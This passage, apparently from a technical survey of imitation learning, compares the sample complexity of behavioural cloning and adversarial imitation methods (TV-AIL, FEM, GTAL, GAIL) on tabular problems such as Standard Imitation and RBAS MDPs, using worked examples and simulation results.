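FEM, GTAL and GAIL have the same structure but replace the sum of absolute differences with other distances. The choice of distance determines which penalties the adversary may use. TV-AIL's adversary can set each entry of its penalty table anywhere between −1 and 1, so the true reward is always among its options. In FEM and GTAL, the adversary faces a fixed limit on the combined size of all the entries in each step's table.

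| Method | Distance at each step | Limit on the adversary's penalties at each step | Bound in the running example, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV-AIL | Sum of absolute differences (ℓ1) | Each between −1 and 1 | 4.5 |
| FEM | Square root of the sum of squared differences (ℓ2) | Squares sum to at most 1 | 6.3 |
| GTAL | Largest single difference (ℓ∞) | Absolute values sum to at most 1 | 40 |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Set by a classifier's output | No comparable theorem |

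The FEM and GTAL figures leave out constants and come from rescaling. A reward table with |S||A| entries of up to 1 can have squares summing to |S||A|, so we must divide it by √(|S||A|) to fit FEM's budget. We then multiply the resulting error by the same factor. FEM's counting error is at most about 1/√N per step for any number of states, so rescaling it and summing over H steps gives H√(|S||A|/N). Xu and colleagues give FEM's bound in this form, although their 2021 preprint lists it without the factor |A|. For GTAL the rescaling factor is |S||A|, which gives H|S||A|/√N.

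These larger bounds are weak evidence against FEM and GTAL, because the conversion assumes a reward that uses the whole table. Both algorithms were designed for rewards built from a short list of k features, such as a robot's speed or height. According to the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, GTAL then needs on the order of log k/((1 − γ)²ε²) demonstrations, however many states there are. Li and colleagues likewise say that AIL in general is preferable to BC when the class of possible rewards is highly structured. If there is only one candidate reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and the learner needs no demonstrations.

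GAIL is the hardest method to compare with the others. Pinsker's inequality relates GAIL's Jensen–Shannon objective to total variation, but Xu and colleagues omit the analysis that would extend their TV-AIL theorems to GAIL. They left GAIL out of the main comparison in their 2021 preprint because it had no formal guarantee of convergence or sample complexity.

GAIL also faces a problem in continuous spaces, where two finite samples from the same distribution almost never share a point. An unrestricted classifier can therefore tell them apart perfectly, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measured from samples can stay large however much data there is. TV-AIL avoids this problem here because demonstrations in a finite table repeatedly visit the same cells, so the estimate converges.

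The usual remedy is to restrict the classifier. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that GAIL generalises if the class of reward functions is properly controlled. Xu and colleagues (2020) note that a smaller class reduces the estimation error but may be unable to express the true reward. With a class containing only constant functions, every policy would appear to match the expert perfectly. Their bound is linear in the effective horizon, but it includes an estimation term that again shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded state-action pairs.

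### Comparing the two worst cases

Let x = H√(|S|/N). AIL's bound is x, and BC's bound, |S|H²/N, is x². The two are equal when x = 1, which happens at

N = |S|H².

In the running example, the two bounds cross at 200,000 demonstrations. With fewer, x is greater than 1, so squaring it makes it larger and AIL has the smaller bound. With more, x is below 1 and BC has the smaller bound. The table caps both bounds at 100, the largest possible gap, and ignores constants.

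| Demonstrations N | AIL's bound | BC's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.6 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Longer episodes extend the range in which AIL has the smaller bound: doubling the horizon moves the crossing to four times as many demonstrations.

However, the position of the crossing depends heavily on the constants. AIL's bound has a constant of 1 in the derivation above, but BC's has a constant of 4/9, which moves the crossing from 200,000 demonstrations to about 40,000. If we also count only the rewards that remain after a mistake, BC's bound at 10,000 demonstrations falls to 4.5, the same as AIL's, and the crossing moves to about 10,000. |S|H² describes how the crossing scales with the size of the problem, but it is a poor guide to when an engineer should switch methods.

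The difference in rates is more robust. In a table of guarantees from September 2026, Zhou and colleagues still list 1/ε² expert trajectories for AIL methods with general function classes and 1/ε for BC with a deterministic expert, both for the plain imitation gap. The AIL method in their table that reaches 1/ε on this criterion is tabular, assumes a deterministic expert and replaces the raw counts with a better estimate.

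The hard instances for BC and AIL differ, as Xu and colleagues concluded in 2021, so even exact constants would not settle which method to use on a given problem. BC does worst on problems like Reset Cliff. AIL does worst when, because of chance variation in the counts, it can match them better by departing from actions it has already seen the expert take.

An experiment in the 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues shows that a bound can be far above the actual result. On their 1,000-step problem with 19 good states, a single demonstration left a total counting error of 1,894.74, close to the maximum of 2,000. The derivation then gives no useful guarantee, since the gap cannot exceed 1,000 anyway, but TV-AIL's measured gap was 0.71.

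Training both methods and keeping the better policy does not always help either. Swamy and colleagues combine a hard instance for BC with a hard instance for AIL, and a fair coin flip determines which one applies. Each method then has a constant probability of incurring its worst-case loss, up to constant factors, and the better of the two policies is still statistically suboptimal.

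## Where behavioural cloning wins: states that do not lead to one another

In Standard Imitation, the test problem on which BC beats AIL, the environment draws a state at the start of the episode, and the agent stays in that state for all H steps, whatever it does. At each step, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond*, adapted the problem from a construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, giving every state the same starting probability to bring out AIL's sampling error.

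For example, suppose each visitor to an online shop belongs to one of 20 types, and the shop must choose between two banners on each of 100 pages. The wrong banner earns nothing on that page, but it doesn't change the visitor's type or what the visitor sees next.

### Matching one step at a time

Because the agent never leaves its starting state, the recursion for the state-action distribution reduces to

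d_h^π(s,a) = ρ(s) · π_h(a|s).

The policy at step h now appears only in the distribution for step h. AIL's objective therefore splits into H separate one-step problems, and the counts at later steps give no information about whether an earlier action was right.

The problem also splits by state. Let x be the probability that the learner takes the expert's action in state s at a given step. Every demonstration stays where it started, so the estimate d̂(s) is the share of demonstrations that started in s, and it is the same at every step. TV-AIL's loss for that state and step is

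loss(x) = | ρ(s)·x − d̂(s) | + ρ(s)·(1 − x).

The first term is the mismatch on the expert's action. The second is the probability the learner assigns to other actions, which never occur in the demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues work through an example with two states, two actions and one step. An episode is equally likely to start in either state, but of ten demonstrations, four start in the first state and six in the second. The table shows what happens if the learner always copies the expert in the second state and sometimes errs in the first.

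| Error rate in the first state | Mismatch on the expert's action there | Mismatch on the other action there | Mismatch in the second state | Total loss | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Under TV-AIL's objective, the expert's policy is no better than a policy that errs on 20% of its visits to the first state, because both have a loss of 0.2. The learner starts in that state half the time, so the second policy earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 less than the possible reward of 1.

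BC makes no error on the same data, because it has seen the expert act in both states.

Xu and colleagues call distribution matching "weak" because AIL may choose a wrong action even in a state that the demonstrations cover. This can happen even though AIL is given the exact starting probability of each state, 0.5, in the known-transition setting. Vanilla AIL uses these probabilities to calculate how often its own policies visit each state, but it still takes 0.4 and 0.6 as its targets.

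### The size of the loss

The same thing happens in every state that appears less often in the demonstrations than it should. As x rises from 0, the loss falls until ρ(s)·x reaches d̂(s). Beyond that point, each further increase in x adds as much mismatch on the expert's action as it removes from the other actions, and the loss stays flat. Xu and colleagues prove that the optimal policies for TV-AIL are therefore exactly these:

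- where d̂(s) ≥ ρ(s), the learner always takes the expert's action;
- where d̂(s) < ρ(s), it takes the expert's action with any probability between d̂(s)/ρ(s) and 1.

The worst of these tied policies uses the lower end of the range everywhere. In each under-counted state it then loses ρ(s) − d̂(s) per step. As in the derivation of the generic bound, the total shortfall is half of the estimation error, so

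gap of the worst tied policy = ½ · E‖d̂ − d^E‖.

In the two-state example, the estimation error ‖d̂ − d^E‖ is 0.2 and the gap is 0.1. The estimation error is also the upper bound on the gap derived earlier for every tabular problem, so on Standard Imitation the worst tied policy has a gap within a factor of two of that bound.

The lower bound needs an assumption about how TV-AIL breaks ties, because the expert's policy is also optimal for TV-AIL and has no gap. Xu and colleagues assume that TV-AIL picks uniformly at random from its optimal policies. The probability of the expert's action in an under-counted state is then, on average, halfway between d̂(s)/ρ(s) and 1, and the gap is a quarter of the estimation error.

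It remains to show that the estimation error can be large. When N is at most of order |S|, the proof uses a nearly uniform start, for which the demonstrations miss states with a constant share of the total probability. For larger N it uses a known result that the error of raw counts is of order √(|S|/N) on the hardest distribution. Multiplying by H gives an instance of Standard Imitation on which

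gap ≥ constant · min{ H, H√(|S|/N) }.

This matches the generic upper bound, so TV-AIL's worst case under random tie-breaking is known up to a constant.

BC can do much better on the same problem. It errs only when an episode starts in a state where no demonstration started, and with two actions it then guesses wrongly half the time. A wrong guess loses one unit of reward and leaves the agent in the same state, so BC's gap is H/2 times the missing mass. This gap grows in proportion to H, whereas on Reset Cliff it grows in proportion to H².

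For the running example, with 20 equally likely states, two actions and 100 steps, both gaps can be calculated directly.

| Demonstrations N | BC | TV-AIL, random ties | TV-AIL, worst tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 2,000 | effectively 0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 20,000 | effectively 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With 200 demonstrations, each state appears about ten times, give or take three. The demonstrations almost certainly include every state, and BC loses about 0.002 out of 100. TV-AIL loses 12.2 if it picks the worst tied policy and 6.1 if it picks at random. With random picks, TV-AIL would need about 2.5 billion demonstrations to reduce its loss to BC's level.

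The worst-case bounds give the opposite ranking. At N = 200, the generic bound for AIL is 31.6, while BC's is no better than the trivial bound of 100. Both bounds hold on this problem, but BC's actual gap is about 50,000 times smaller than its bound.

The first two rows show that BC has no advantage when the sample is very small. As long as N is no larger than the number of equally likely states, any state that appears in the demonstrations has an estimated frequency of at least 1/N, which is at least its true frequency, so only the missing states are under-counted. TV-AIL copies the expert in every other state, and in the missing ones it chooses at random and is right half the time, as BC is. AIL starts to do worse than BC only when there are enough demonstrations for a state to appear several times and still be under-counted.

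### What the simulations found

In 2021, Xu and colleagues ran BC and several AIL methods on Standard Imitation. To measure how the gap depends on the number of demonstrations, N, they used 500 states, five actions and 10 steps. They varied N from 100 to 10,000 and averaged the results over 20 runs. On their logarithmic axes, a gap proportional to 1/N appears as a line of slope −1, and a gap proportional to 1/√N as a line of slope −1/2.

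The slopes for FEM, GTAL and online apprenticeship learning (OAL) were all about −1/2. OAL is an AIL method that adjusts both its policy and its reward function in small steps. The authors concluded that the slow rate comes from the algorithms themselves and that a sharper proof could not remove it. BC's gap fell much faster. By the missing-mass calculation, its expected gap in this set-up is about 1.1 out of 10 with 1,000 demonstrations and about 0.0004 with 5,000.

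A second set of runs kept the number of demonstrations at 300 and varied the horizon from 10 to 1,000 steps. The gap grew linearly for every method, including BC, as expected when a mistake loses only one step's reward.

The simulations Xu and colleagues published in 2022 are less informative about which method wins. They used 100 states and either 1 or 100 demonstrations, a range where BC and AIL should perform alike. At 100 steps, TV-AIL's average gap was 49.50 with 1 demonstration and 18.23 with 100. The paper gives no BC results for this problem, but BC's expected gaps would be 49.5 and 18.3. These runs confirm that AIL's loss grows with the horizon on Standard Imitation, but only the 2021 runs show BC outperforming AIL.

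### Is the failure only a matter of breaking ties?

One could object that TV-AIL's objective merely leaves a correct policy tied with several wrong ones here. The learner could break the tie by picking a policy that copies every recorded action. It would then err only in states missing from the data, just as BC does, and the lower bound would no longer apply. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues, includes a rule of this kind.

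For TV-AIL the objection is correct as a matter of mathematics. But vanilla AIL has no such rule, and adding one amounts to adding BC. The game that AIL plays during training does not supply it either. In the two-state example, suppose the adversary changes each penalty in proportion to the mismatch, starting from zero, and the learner always takes the action with the lower penalty. If the learner takes the expert's action in the first state with probability x, the penalty on that action changes at a rate of 0.5x − 0.4 and the penalty on the other action at a rate of 0.5(1 − x). The learner keeps switching to the cheaper action, which holds the two penalties level, and that requires

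0.5x − 0.4 = 0.5 − 0.5x, so x = 0.9.

Until the penalties reach their cap of 1, the learner errs on 10% of its visits to a state where it has seen the expert act four times. This is the midpoint of the tied range, and random tie-breaking gives the same average.

A tie-breaking rule would not help FEM, because its optimum in the two-state example is unique. FEM minimises a squared distance, in which one difference of 0.1 counts for more than two of 0.05. The squared differences add up to 0.02 for the expert's policy, but only 0.015 for a policy that errs 10% of the time in the first state. The second policy is the optimum, and its gap is 0.05. FEM's slow rate in the 2021 simulations is therefore a consequence of the distance it minimises.

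The same calculation gives a different result for GAIL. An action that never occurs in the demonstrations must have come from the learner, so the classifier can give it the maximum penalty. A recorded action in an over-visited state is only weak evidence that the learner took it. In the two-state example, the Jensen–Shannon objective is about 0.010 for the expert's policy and 0.074 for the policy that errs 20% of the time. With exact optimisation and an unrestricted classifier, GAIL would therefore copy every recorded action on Standard Imitation, and its gap would come only from states missing from the demonstrations.

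Xu and colleagues suggest that GAIL may share TV-AIL's dependence on the horizon on this kind of problem, and their GAIL runs gave nearly the same gaps as TV-AIL. But with no more demonstrations than states, those gaps come from states that no demonstration visited, so they are not evidence that GAIL errs in states that the demonstrations visited. The choice of distance matters more on Standard Imitation than Xu and colleagues expected, and the lower bound for TV-AIL is not a result about GAIL.

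Besides breaking ties in favour of recorded actions, another remedy is to estimate the expert's distribution better. The 2021 simulations included TAIL, which uses the known dynamics to improve this estimate. TAIL has no rule about copying recorded actions, yet its gap fell much faster than those of FEM, GTAL and OAL. Estimating the distribution from raw counts is therefore an essential part of the failure.

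### How common such problems are

Xu and colleagues write that this failure "may rarely hold in practice", because states are seldom both isolated from one another and impossible to leave. Taken literally, that is surely right, because hardly any control problem keeps the agent in one state for the whole episode. The robot tasks that made AIL popular are very unlike Standard Imitation, since every movement changes the next state.

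However, TV-AIL can have the same problem when wrong actions do lasting harm. Suppose we add a trap to the two-state example, so that a wrong action in either state leads permanently to a third state with no reward, while the expert's action keeps the agent where it is. A learner that errs on 20% of its visits to the first state at step 1, and never again, has probability 0.4 of being in the first state at every later step, 0.5 of being in the second and 0.1 of being in the trap. Its loss at each of those steps is 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, the same as the expert's. TV-AIL still cannot distinguish the two policies, even though the learner's loses a tenth of the total reward. This happens because the expert never moves between the two states, so the excess of visits to one cannot turn into later visits to the other.

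Some practical tasks are like this. A delivery robot may receive its destination at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. If the destination is part of the state, no action turns a trip to one room into a trip to another, and the demonstrations may by chance contain too few trips to one room. Vanilla AIL would then try to match the wrong proportions of trips.

This also requires the proportions to be random. If every episode started in the same state, all demonstrations in Standard Imitation would be identical and the counts would be exact. Li and colleagues find the same dependence in a more general setting. Their model-based AIL algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations when the system is deterministic and 1/ε² when it is random, whereas the number BC needs depends on whether the expert is random. In this respect, a deterministic expert in a random environment therefore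 favours BC most.

In the delivery robot problem, unlike in Standard Imitation, each destination comes with many positions that lead to one another. Matching the counts for all those positions at later steps restricts the learner's choices further and may remove some or all of the ties. Neither the lower bound nor the simulations cover this case.

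## Where adversarial imitation wins: mistakes that cannot be undone

On Standard Imitation, AIL learns nothing about an action from later steps, because the agent stays in the same state whatever it does. But when a wrong action rules out all further reward, AIL can use the counts at later steps to work out which earlier actions were right, and so copy the expert in states that no demonstration reached. Xu and colleagues proved this in 2022 for a class of problems they call RBAS MDPs ("reachable bad absorbing states").

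### The conditions

An MDP and its expert belong to the class if they meet these conditions:

- Every state is either good or bad.
- In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns 0. Bad states give no reward.
- From any good state, the expert's action leads only to good states, and each good state has a positive probability of coming next.
- From any good state, every other action leads to a bad state.
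- No action leads out of the bad states.

Reset Cliff meets all these conditions, so the class includes BC's worst case. Xu and colleagues based the conditions on simulated robots that fall over after a wrong action and Atari games such as Pong and Breakout, where a wrong move can end the game.

### An example with one missing state

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two good states, one bad state and two steps. An episode starts in one of the good states, each with probability 0.5. The expert's action leads to either good state, again with probability 0.5 each, and a wrong action leads to the bad state. The learner has two demonstrations. Both start in the first good state, and at step 2 one is still there and the other is in the second. The demonstrations therefore include the expert's action in each good state at each step, except in the second good state at step 1.

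Behavioural cloning (BC) guesses in that state. Episodes start there half the time, BC guesses wrongly half the time, and a wrong guess at step 1 loses both rewards, so its gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.

For TV-AIL, let β be the probability of taking the expert's action in the missing state, and suppose the learner copies the expert everywhere else, as the optimal policy does. At step 1, all the demonstrations start in the first state, but the learner starts in each of the two states with probability 0.5. The mismatch is therefore 0.5 in each state, however the learner divides its visits to the missing state between the two actions. The loss at step 1 is 1 for every β, so this step alone gives no reason to prefer the expert's action.

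At step 2, the learner is in the bad state with probability 0.5(1 − β) and in each good state with probability 0.25(1 + β). The demonstrations give each good state a share of 0.5 and never visit the bad one. The loss at step 2 is

2 · | 0.25(1 + β) − 0.5 | + 0.5(1 − β) = 1 − β,

and the total is 2 − β. The only minimum is at β = 1, where the learner always takes the expert's action in a state where it has never seen the expert act.

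| β | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 2 | Total loss | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 (BC's policy) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (the expert's policy) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result does not depend on the step 2 counts equalling the true probabilities, as they do here. If both demonstrations had been in the first state at step 2, the total loss would be 2.5 − 0.5β, which is still smallest at β = 1. The second state would then be missing from the demonstrations at step 2 as well. Since no step follows, TV-AIL would have to guess there, and random guesses would lose 0.25 on average.

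### Why later steps correct earlier ones

The proof for the whole class uses backward induction. It starts near the end of the episode and works towards the beginning, showing at each step that the best policy copies the expert if it also does so at the later steps. Xu and colleagues call this a stage-coupled analysis. The generic derivation bounds the error at each step separately.

The learner's choice at step h affects the loss at that step and at every later one. At step h itself, as on Standard Imitation, the loss falls or stays flat as the probability of the expert's action rises. The expert's action is therefore always among the best choices for that step's loss, though other choices may tie with it, and the later losses break these ties.

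Take a later step at which the learner copies the expert in every good state, and let B be the probability that it is in a bad state by then. The demonstrations never visit bad states, so the loss at that step is

Σ_(good s) | d(s) − d̂(s) | + B.

The demonstrations' shares d̂(s) add up to 1, while the learner's probabilities d(s) of being in the good states add up to 1 − B. So if B is above 0, the learner visits at least one good state less often than the demonstrations did.

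Now let the learner take the expert's action slightly more often at step h, which moves a small probability δ from the bad states to the good ones at the later step. Some fraction f of δ goes to the states that the learner was visiting too rarely. This fraction is positive because the expert's action can lead to every good state. The loss changes in three places:

- it falls by δ in the bad states;
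- it falls by fδ in the under-visited good states;
- it rises by at most (1 − f)δ in the other good states.

In total, the loss falls by at least 2fδ. Copying the expert more often at step h always reduces the later losses, so the only optimum is to copy it every time, whether or not the state appears in the data. In the two-step example, f is 1, and raising β from 0 to 1 moves a probability of 0.5, which lowers the loss by 1.

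This argument works only for states that the learner reaches, since its action in any other state makes no difference. Xu and colleagues show that an optimal policy can reach every good state. If the learner never took the expert's action at some step, it would be in a bad state for the rest of the episode and incur the maximum loss of 2 at every later step. An optimal policy must therefore take the expert's action in at least one good state at each step, and that action can lead to any good state.

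TV-AIL's loss is not convex in the policy, because the probability of reaching a state is a product of action probabilities from earlier steps. A policy that no small change can improve might therefore still be worse than the best one. Backward induction nevertheless identifies the global optimum.

The last step, H, is the only one where TV-AIL may not copy the expert, because no later loss breaks ties there. At that step it faces a one-step version of Standard Imitation, so it guesses in states missing from the demonstrations and may err in states they visited too rarely. The induction therefore needs a separate argument for the loss at step H. Xu and colleagues show that the learner still takes the expert's action with positive probability in every state that the demonstrations visited at that step, which is enough for the loss to favour the expert's action at earlier steps.

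### A bound without the horizon

On an RBAS MDP, TV-AIL therefore behaves exactly like the expert for H − 1 steps and reaches the last step with the expert's own distribution over states. Only one reward is still at stake. Applying the generic derivation to that single step gives

expected gap ≤ min{ 1, 2√((|S| − 1)/N) }.

TV-AIL's bound does not depend on the horizon, and the gap is at most 1 even with a single demonstration. BC's bound on the same class is of order min{H, |S|H²/N}, and BC's gap reaches that order on Reset Cliff. The argument for TV-AIL uses nothing about the rewards except the limit of 1 on each, so its bound holds for any such reward function with the same dynamics and expert.

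In the running example with 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.087 for TV-AIL and 8.9 for BC. The actual gaps on Reset Cliff are smaller but differ by a larger factor. The last-step counts have an expected total error of about 0.0017. With random tie-breaking, TV-AIL loses a quarter of that, or 0.0004, while BC loses 1.65.

### When behavioural cloning catches up

For large N, BC's bound eventually becomes the smaller one, because it shrinks as 1/N and TV-AIL's only as 1/√N. Leaving out constants,

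|S|H²/N = √(|S|/N) gives N = |S|H⁴.

In the running example, this is 2 billion demonstrations, by which point both bounds have fallen to 0.0001. Xu and colleagues conclude that BC's advantage may seldom appear in practice.

The two worst-case bounds cross at N = |S|H⁴, but on a fixed problem BC can overtake adversarial imitation at a much smaller N. The table gives expected gaps for an RBAS MDP with 19 equally likely good states, one bad state, two actions and 100 steps.

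| Demonstrations N | BC | TV-AIL, random ties | TV-AIL with BC's action at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 95.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 0.085 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00001 |
| 400 | 0.000001 | 0.04 | effectively 0 |

BC overtakes TV-AIL at about 200 demonstrations, because by then the data almost certainly include every good state at every step, while TV-AIL's last-step error still shrinks only as 1/√N. The difference matters little in practice, since both methods then lose less than 0.1 out of 100. But BC overtakes TV-AIL at a sample size ten million times smaller than the formula suggests.

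The last column shows one of two repairs that Xu and colleagues propose. It replaces TV-AIL's policy at step H with BC's, which reduces the bound to order min{1, |S|/N}. The other adds a matching loss for the state after the last action, so that step H also has a later step to correct it. With the first repair, TV-AIL never does worse than BC on an RBAS MDP if both guess in the same way, because it makes the same mistakes as BC at the last step and none before.

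### When the optimiser stops early

The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the matching loss. If its policy's loss instead exceeds the minimum by Δ, the generic analysis adds at most Δ to the bound on the gap. In the stage-coupled analysis, the proof by Xu and colleagues adds 4Δ/c, where c measures how easily the learner gets from one good state to another.

If the learner takes the expert's action in one good state and then follows its own policy, it has some probability of being in a second good state at a given later step. The value of c is the smallest such probability over all pairs of good states and all pairs of steps. The theorem also requires that, at every step, the policy sometimes takes the expert's action in at least one good state.

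The proof above suggests why the bound divides by c. Moving probability δ from good states to bad ones lowers the reward at each later step by δ, but it may raise the matching loss at that step by only about 2fδ, and f can be as small as c. If c is small, a policy can therefore lose a lot of reward while its matching loss stays close to the minimum.

With 19 good states, c cannot exceed 1/19, so the theorem's multiplier on Δ is at least 76. On the Reset Cliff built for 10,000 demonstrations, some good states have a probability of only 1 in 10,001 per draw, so the multiplier is at least 40,000. To keep the extra term below 1, the optimiser must come within 0.000025 of the minimum of a loss that can be as large as 200.

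The value of c also falls if the learned policy might enter a bad state between the two steps. So with an imperfect optimiser, the guarantee is horizon-free only if Δ/c does not grow with H, which the theorem does not ensure.

In their simulations, Xu and colleagues measured Δ/c for policies trained by a gradient method from one demonstration. The ratio rose only slightly, from 0.42 at 100 steps to 0.44 at 2,000. Since c was at most 1/19, the optimiser must have come within about 0.023 of the minimum. This is very precise, given that the minimum at 1,000 steps is about 1,895. Xu and colleagues leave open why gradient methods find such good solutions. They computed the dynamics exactly in a small table, so the result does not show that a neural network trained on sampled episodes would come as close.

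### What the simulations found

Each gap below is an average over 20 runs on the problem with 19 equally likely good states.

| Steps H | Demonstrations N | BC | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 98.89 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 1 | 498.91 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 998.87 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,998.88 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 998.57 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 997.60 | 0.55 |

With one demonstration, BC lost almost all the reward at every horizon, while TV-AIL lost less than one unit. TV-AIL's counting error was still close to the maximum, at about 1,895 for 1,000 steps.

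The last step alone can account for TV-AIL's loss. One demonstration leaves 18 of the 19 good states unvisited at that step, so a learner that guesses at random in those states loses 0.47 on average, and one that always guesses wrongly loses 0.95. The measured loss of 0.71 lies between the two.

Other AIL methods behaved similarly. At 1,000 steps, FEM lost 0.58, GTAL 0.81 and GAIL 0.95, and none of these losses grew much with the horizon. A learner that chose the wrong action in every missing state at the last step would also lose 0.95. The theorem covers only TV-AIL, but these runs suggest that the same correction works for other distances.

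In an earlier set of runs on Reset Cliff itself, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared BC with FEM, GTAL, OAL and TAIL, and found that BC's gap grew with the square of the horizon. As the number of demonstrations N rose, the gaps of all five methods fell roughly as 1/N. For FEM, GTAL and OAL, this is faster than the 1/√N rate in their worst-case bounds. Xu and colleagues explain that Reset Cliff is not a hard problem for AIL.

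The design of the test also contributes to these slopes. Because Reset Cliff changes with N, each rare state appears about once in the data at each step, and its estimated frequency is typically off by about 1/N. The counting error at each step therefore falls as 1/N, whereas on a fixed problem it would fall as 1/√N. The slopes support the theory of BC, but they are not evidence that these AIL methods reach a 1/N rate on a fixed problem.

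### How much of the win comes from knowing the dynamics

In the theorem and in all the simulations above, AIL knows the transition probabilities and BC does not. On an RBAS MDP, this information nearly determines the expert's action, because only that action can lead from one good state to another. A learner with the transition probabilities and a single demonstration can therefore look up the expert's next state and choose the only action that could lead there.

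This rule recovers the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last. It doesn't estimate a distribution or use an adversary. If the learner uses BC's policy at the last step, the rule has the same gap as the repaired TV-AIL. A large part of AIL's advantage over BC on this class therefore comes from knowing the dynamics, and a much simpler method could achieve the same advantage.

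This fits the offline lower bound, which shows that AIL cannot have a better worst case than BC if it neither knows the dynamics nor can interact with the environment. In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested an AIL method called MB-TAIL without giving it the dynamics. It still did better than BC on Reset Cliff, but it had to explore by running its own episodes.

AIL is still more general than the lookup rule. The rule works only because a wrong action can never lead to a good state, so an engineer would have to know this before using it. TV-AIL minimises the same loss on every problem. That loss happens to favour the right actions on RBAS MDPs, but it leaves wrong actions tied with right ones on Standard Imitation.

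The simulations also put BC at a disadvantage by treating each step as a separate problem. In the class Xu and colleagues define, the expert takes the same action in a given state at every step. They assume this only to simplify the notation, but BC could use it by pooling the data from all steps. In one demonstration of 1,000 steps, the expert visits each of the 19 good states about 53 times. Pooled BC would almost certainly learn the whole policy from that demonstration and lose nothing, while TV-AIL lost 0.71. For deterministic policies of this kind, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves a bound on BC's gap to the expert that does not depend on the horizon, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range. Here the total reward can be as high as H, so the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

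### Which conditions matter

Xu and colleagues say, without giving a proof, that their analysis extends to problems with more than one safe action. The expert may then choose among the safe actions at random, as long as the reward depends only on the state. The extension makes the class of problems more realistic, because a robot can usually stay upright with many slightly different movements.

They keep the condition that bad states are absorbing, and describe it as crucial. The two-step example shows why if we change it so that a wrong action loses only that step's reward, and the next good state is drawn just as it is after the expert's action. The learner's distribution at step 2 is then the same for every β, and the total loss is always 1. TV-AIL therefore has to guess in the missing state, as BC does, and both lose 0.25 of reward on average. In the original example, where the mistake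 could not be undone, TV-AIL avoided it and lost no reward. In a longer episode where mistakes can be undone, no later step would correct any of the guesses, and the reward TV-AIL loses would grow with the horizon.

The good states must also lead to one another. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describe the 2022 analysis as limited to MDPs in which the learner can reach the expert's states only by passing through all the expert's earlier states. That condition is not enough by itself. The version of Standard Imitation with an added trap meets it, since a learner that leaves the expert's states can never return, but TV-AIL can still err there because the expert never moves between the two good states. In the proof, f can be zero because extra visits to one state never lead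 to the state that the learner visits too rarely.

Few real tasks allow the expert to move from any good state to any other in a single step. A hopping robot in mid-air cannot reach every other upright position a moment later. The proof suggests a weaker condition might be enough. Moving probability from bad states to good ones never increases a later loss, and it reduces that loss as soon as some of the probability reaches an under-visited state, even if this takes several steps. More steps at the end of the episode might then go uncorrected, so the gap could exceed 1 but might still not grow with the horizon. Xu and colleagues do not prove a result under such a condition.

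Later work on AIL gives more general guarantees using other methods. Moulin and colleagues assume that the dynamics and rewards are linear in known features. Li and colleagues allow general classes of dynamics and reward functions, but their bound is horizon-free only when an episode's total reward is at most 1.

The difference in units also affects how Li and colleagues summarise the 2022 result. Their table gives TV-AIL's sample complexity as |S|/ε² for RBAS MDPs. But with total reward capped at 1, |S|/ε² is the generic bound for every tabular problem. The RBAS theorem's bound converts to |S|/(H²ε²), which is 10,000 times smaller in the running example.

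## Using the known dynamics to estimate the expert better

Vanilla AIL uses the transition probabilities to calculate how often its own policies visit each state, but not to estimate how often the expert does. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues showed how to use the dynamics in the expert estimate too, which removes most of the sampling noise. Algorithms that use their estimate have a smaller worst-case bound than BC and, once there are enough demonstrations, than vanilla AIL.

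### The transition-aware estimate

If the data reveal the expert's action in every cell along a path, the learner can calculate how likely the expert is to follow that path, and doesn't need to count how often it did:

Pr(path) = ρ(s_1) · P_1(s_2|s_1,a_1) · … · P_(h−1)(s_h|s_(h−1),a_(h−1)).

The expert's own choices don't appear in the product because each has probability 1.

The estimate splits the N demonstrations at random into two halves, D₁ and D₂. D₁ covers a path up to step h if every state on the path appears in D₁ at the same step. These states can come from different demonstrations, so D₁ may cover many paths that no single demonstration followed. The estimate is

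d̃_h(s,a) = Σ_(covered paths ending in s,a) Pr(path) + (share of D₂ that reaches s,a at step h by an uncovered path).

The sum over covered paths is exact, and only the share counted in D₂ has sampling error.

The running example has 20^100 possible paths, but the learner can add up the covered ones with a recursion. Let c_h(s) be the probability that the expert reaches state s at step h by a covered path. Then c_1(s) = ρ(s) for every state that D₁ contains at step 1, and

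c_(h+1)(s′) = Σ_s c_h(s) · P_h(s′|s, π^E_h(s))

for every state s′ that D₁ contains at step h + 1. All other entries are zero. This is the recursion for the expert's state-action distribution with the missing cells removed.

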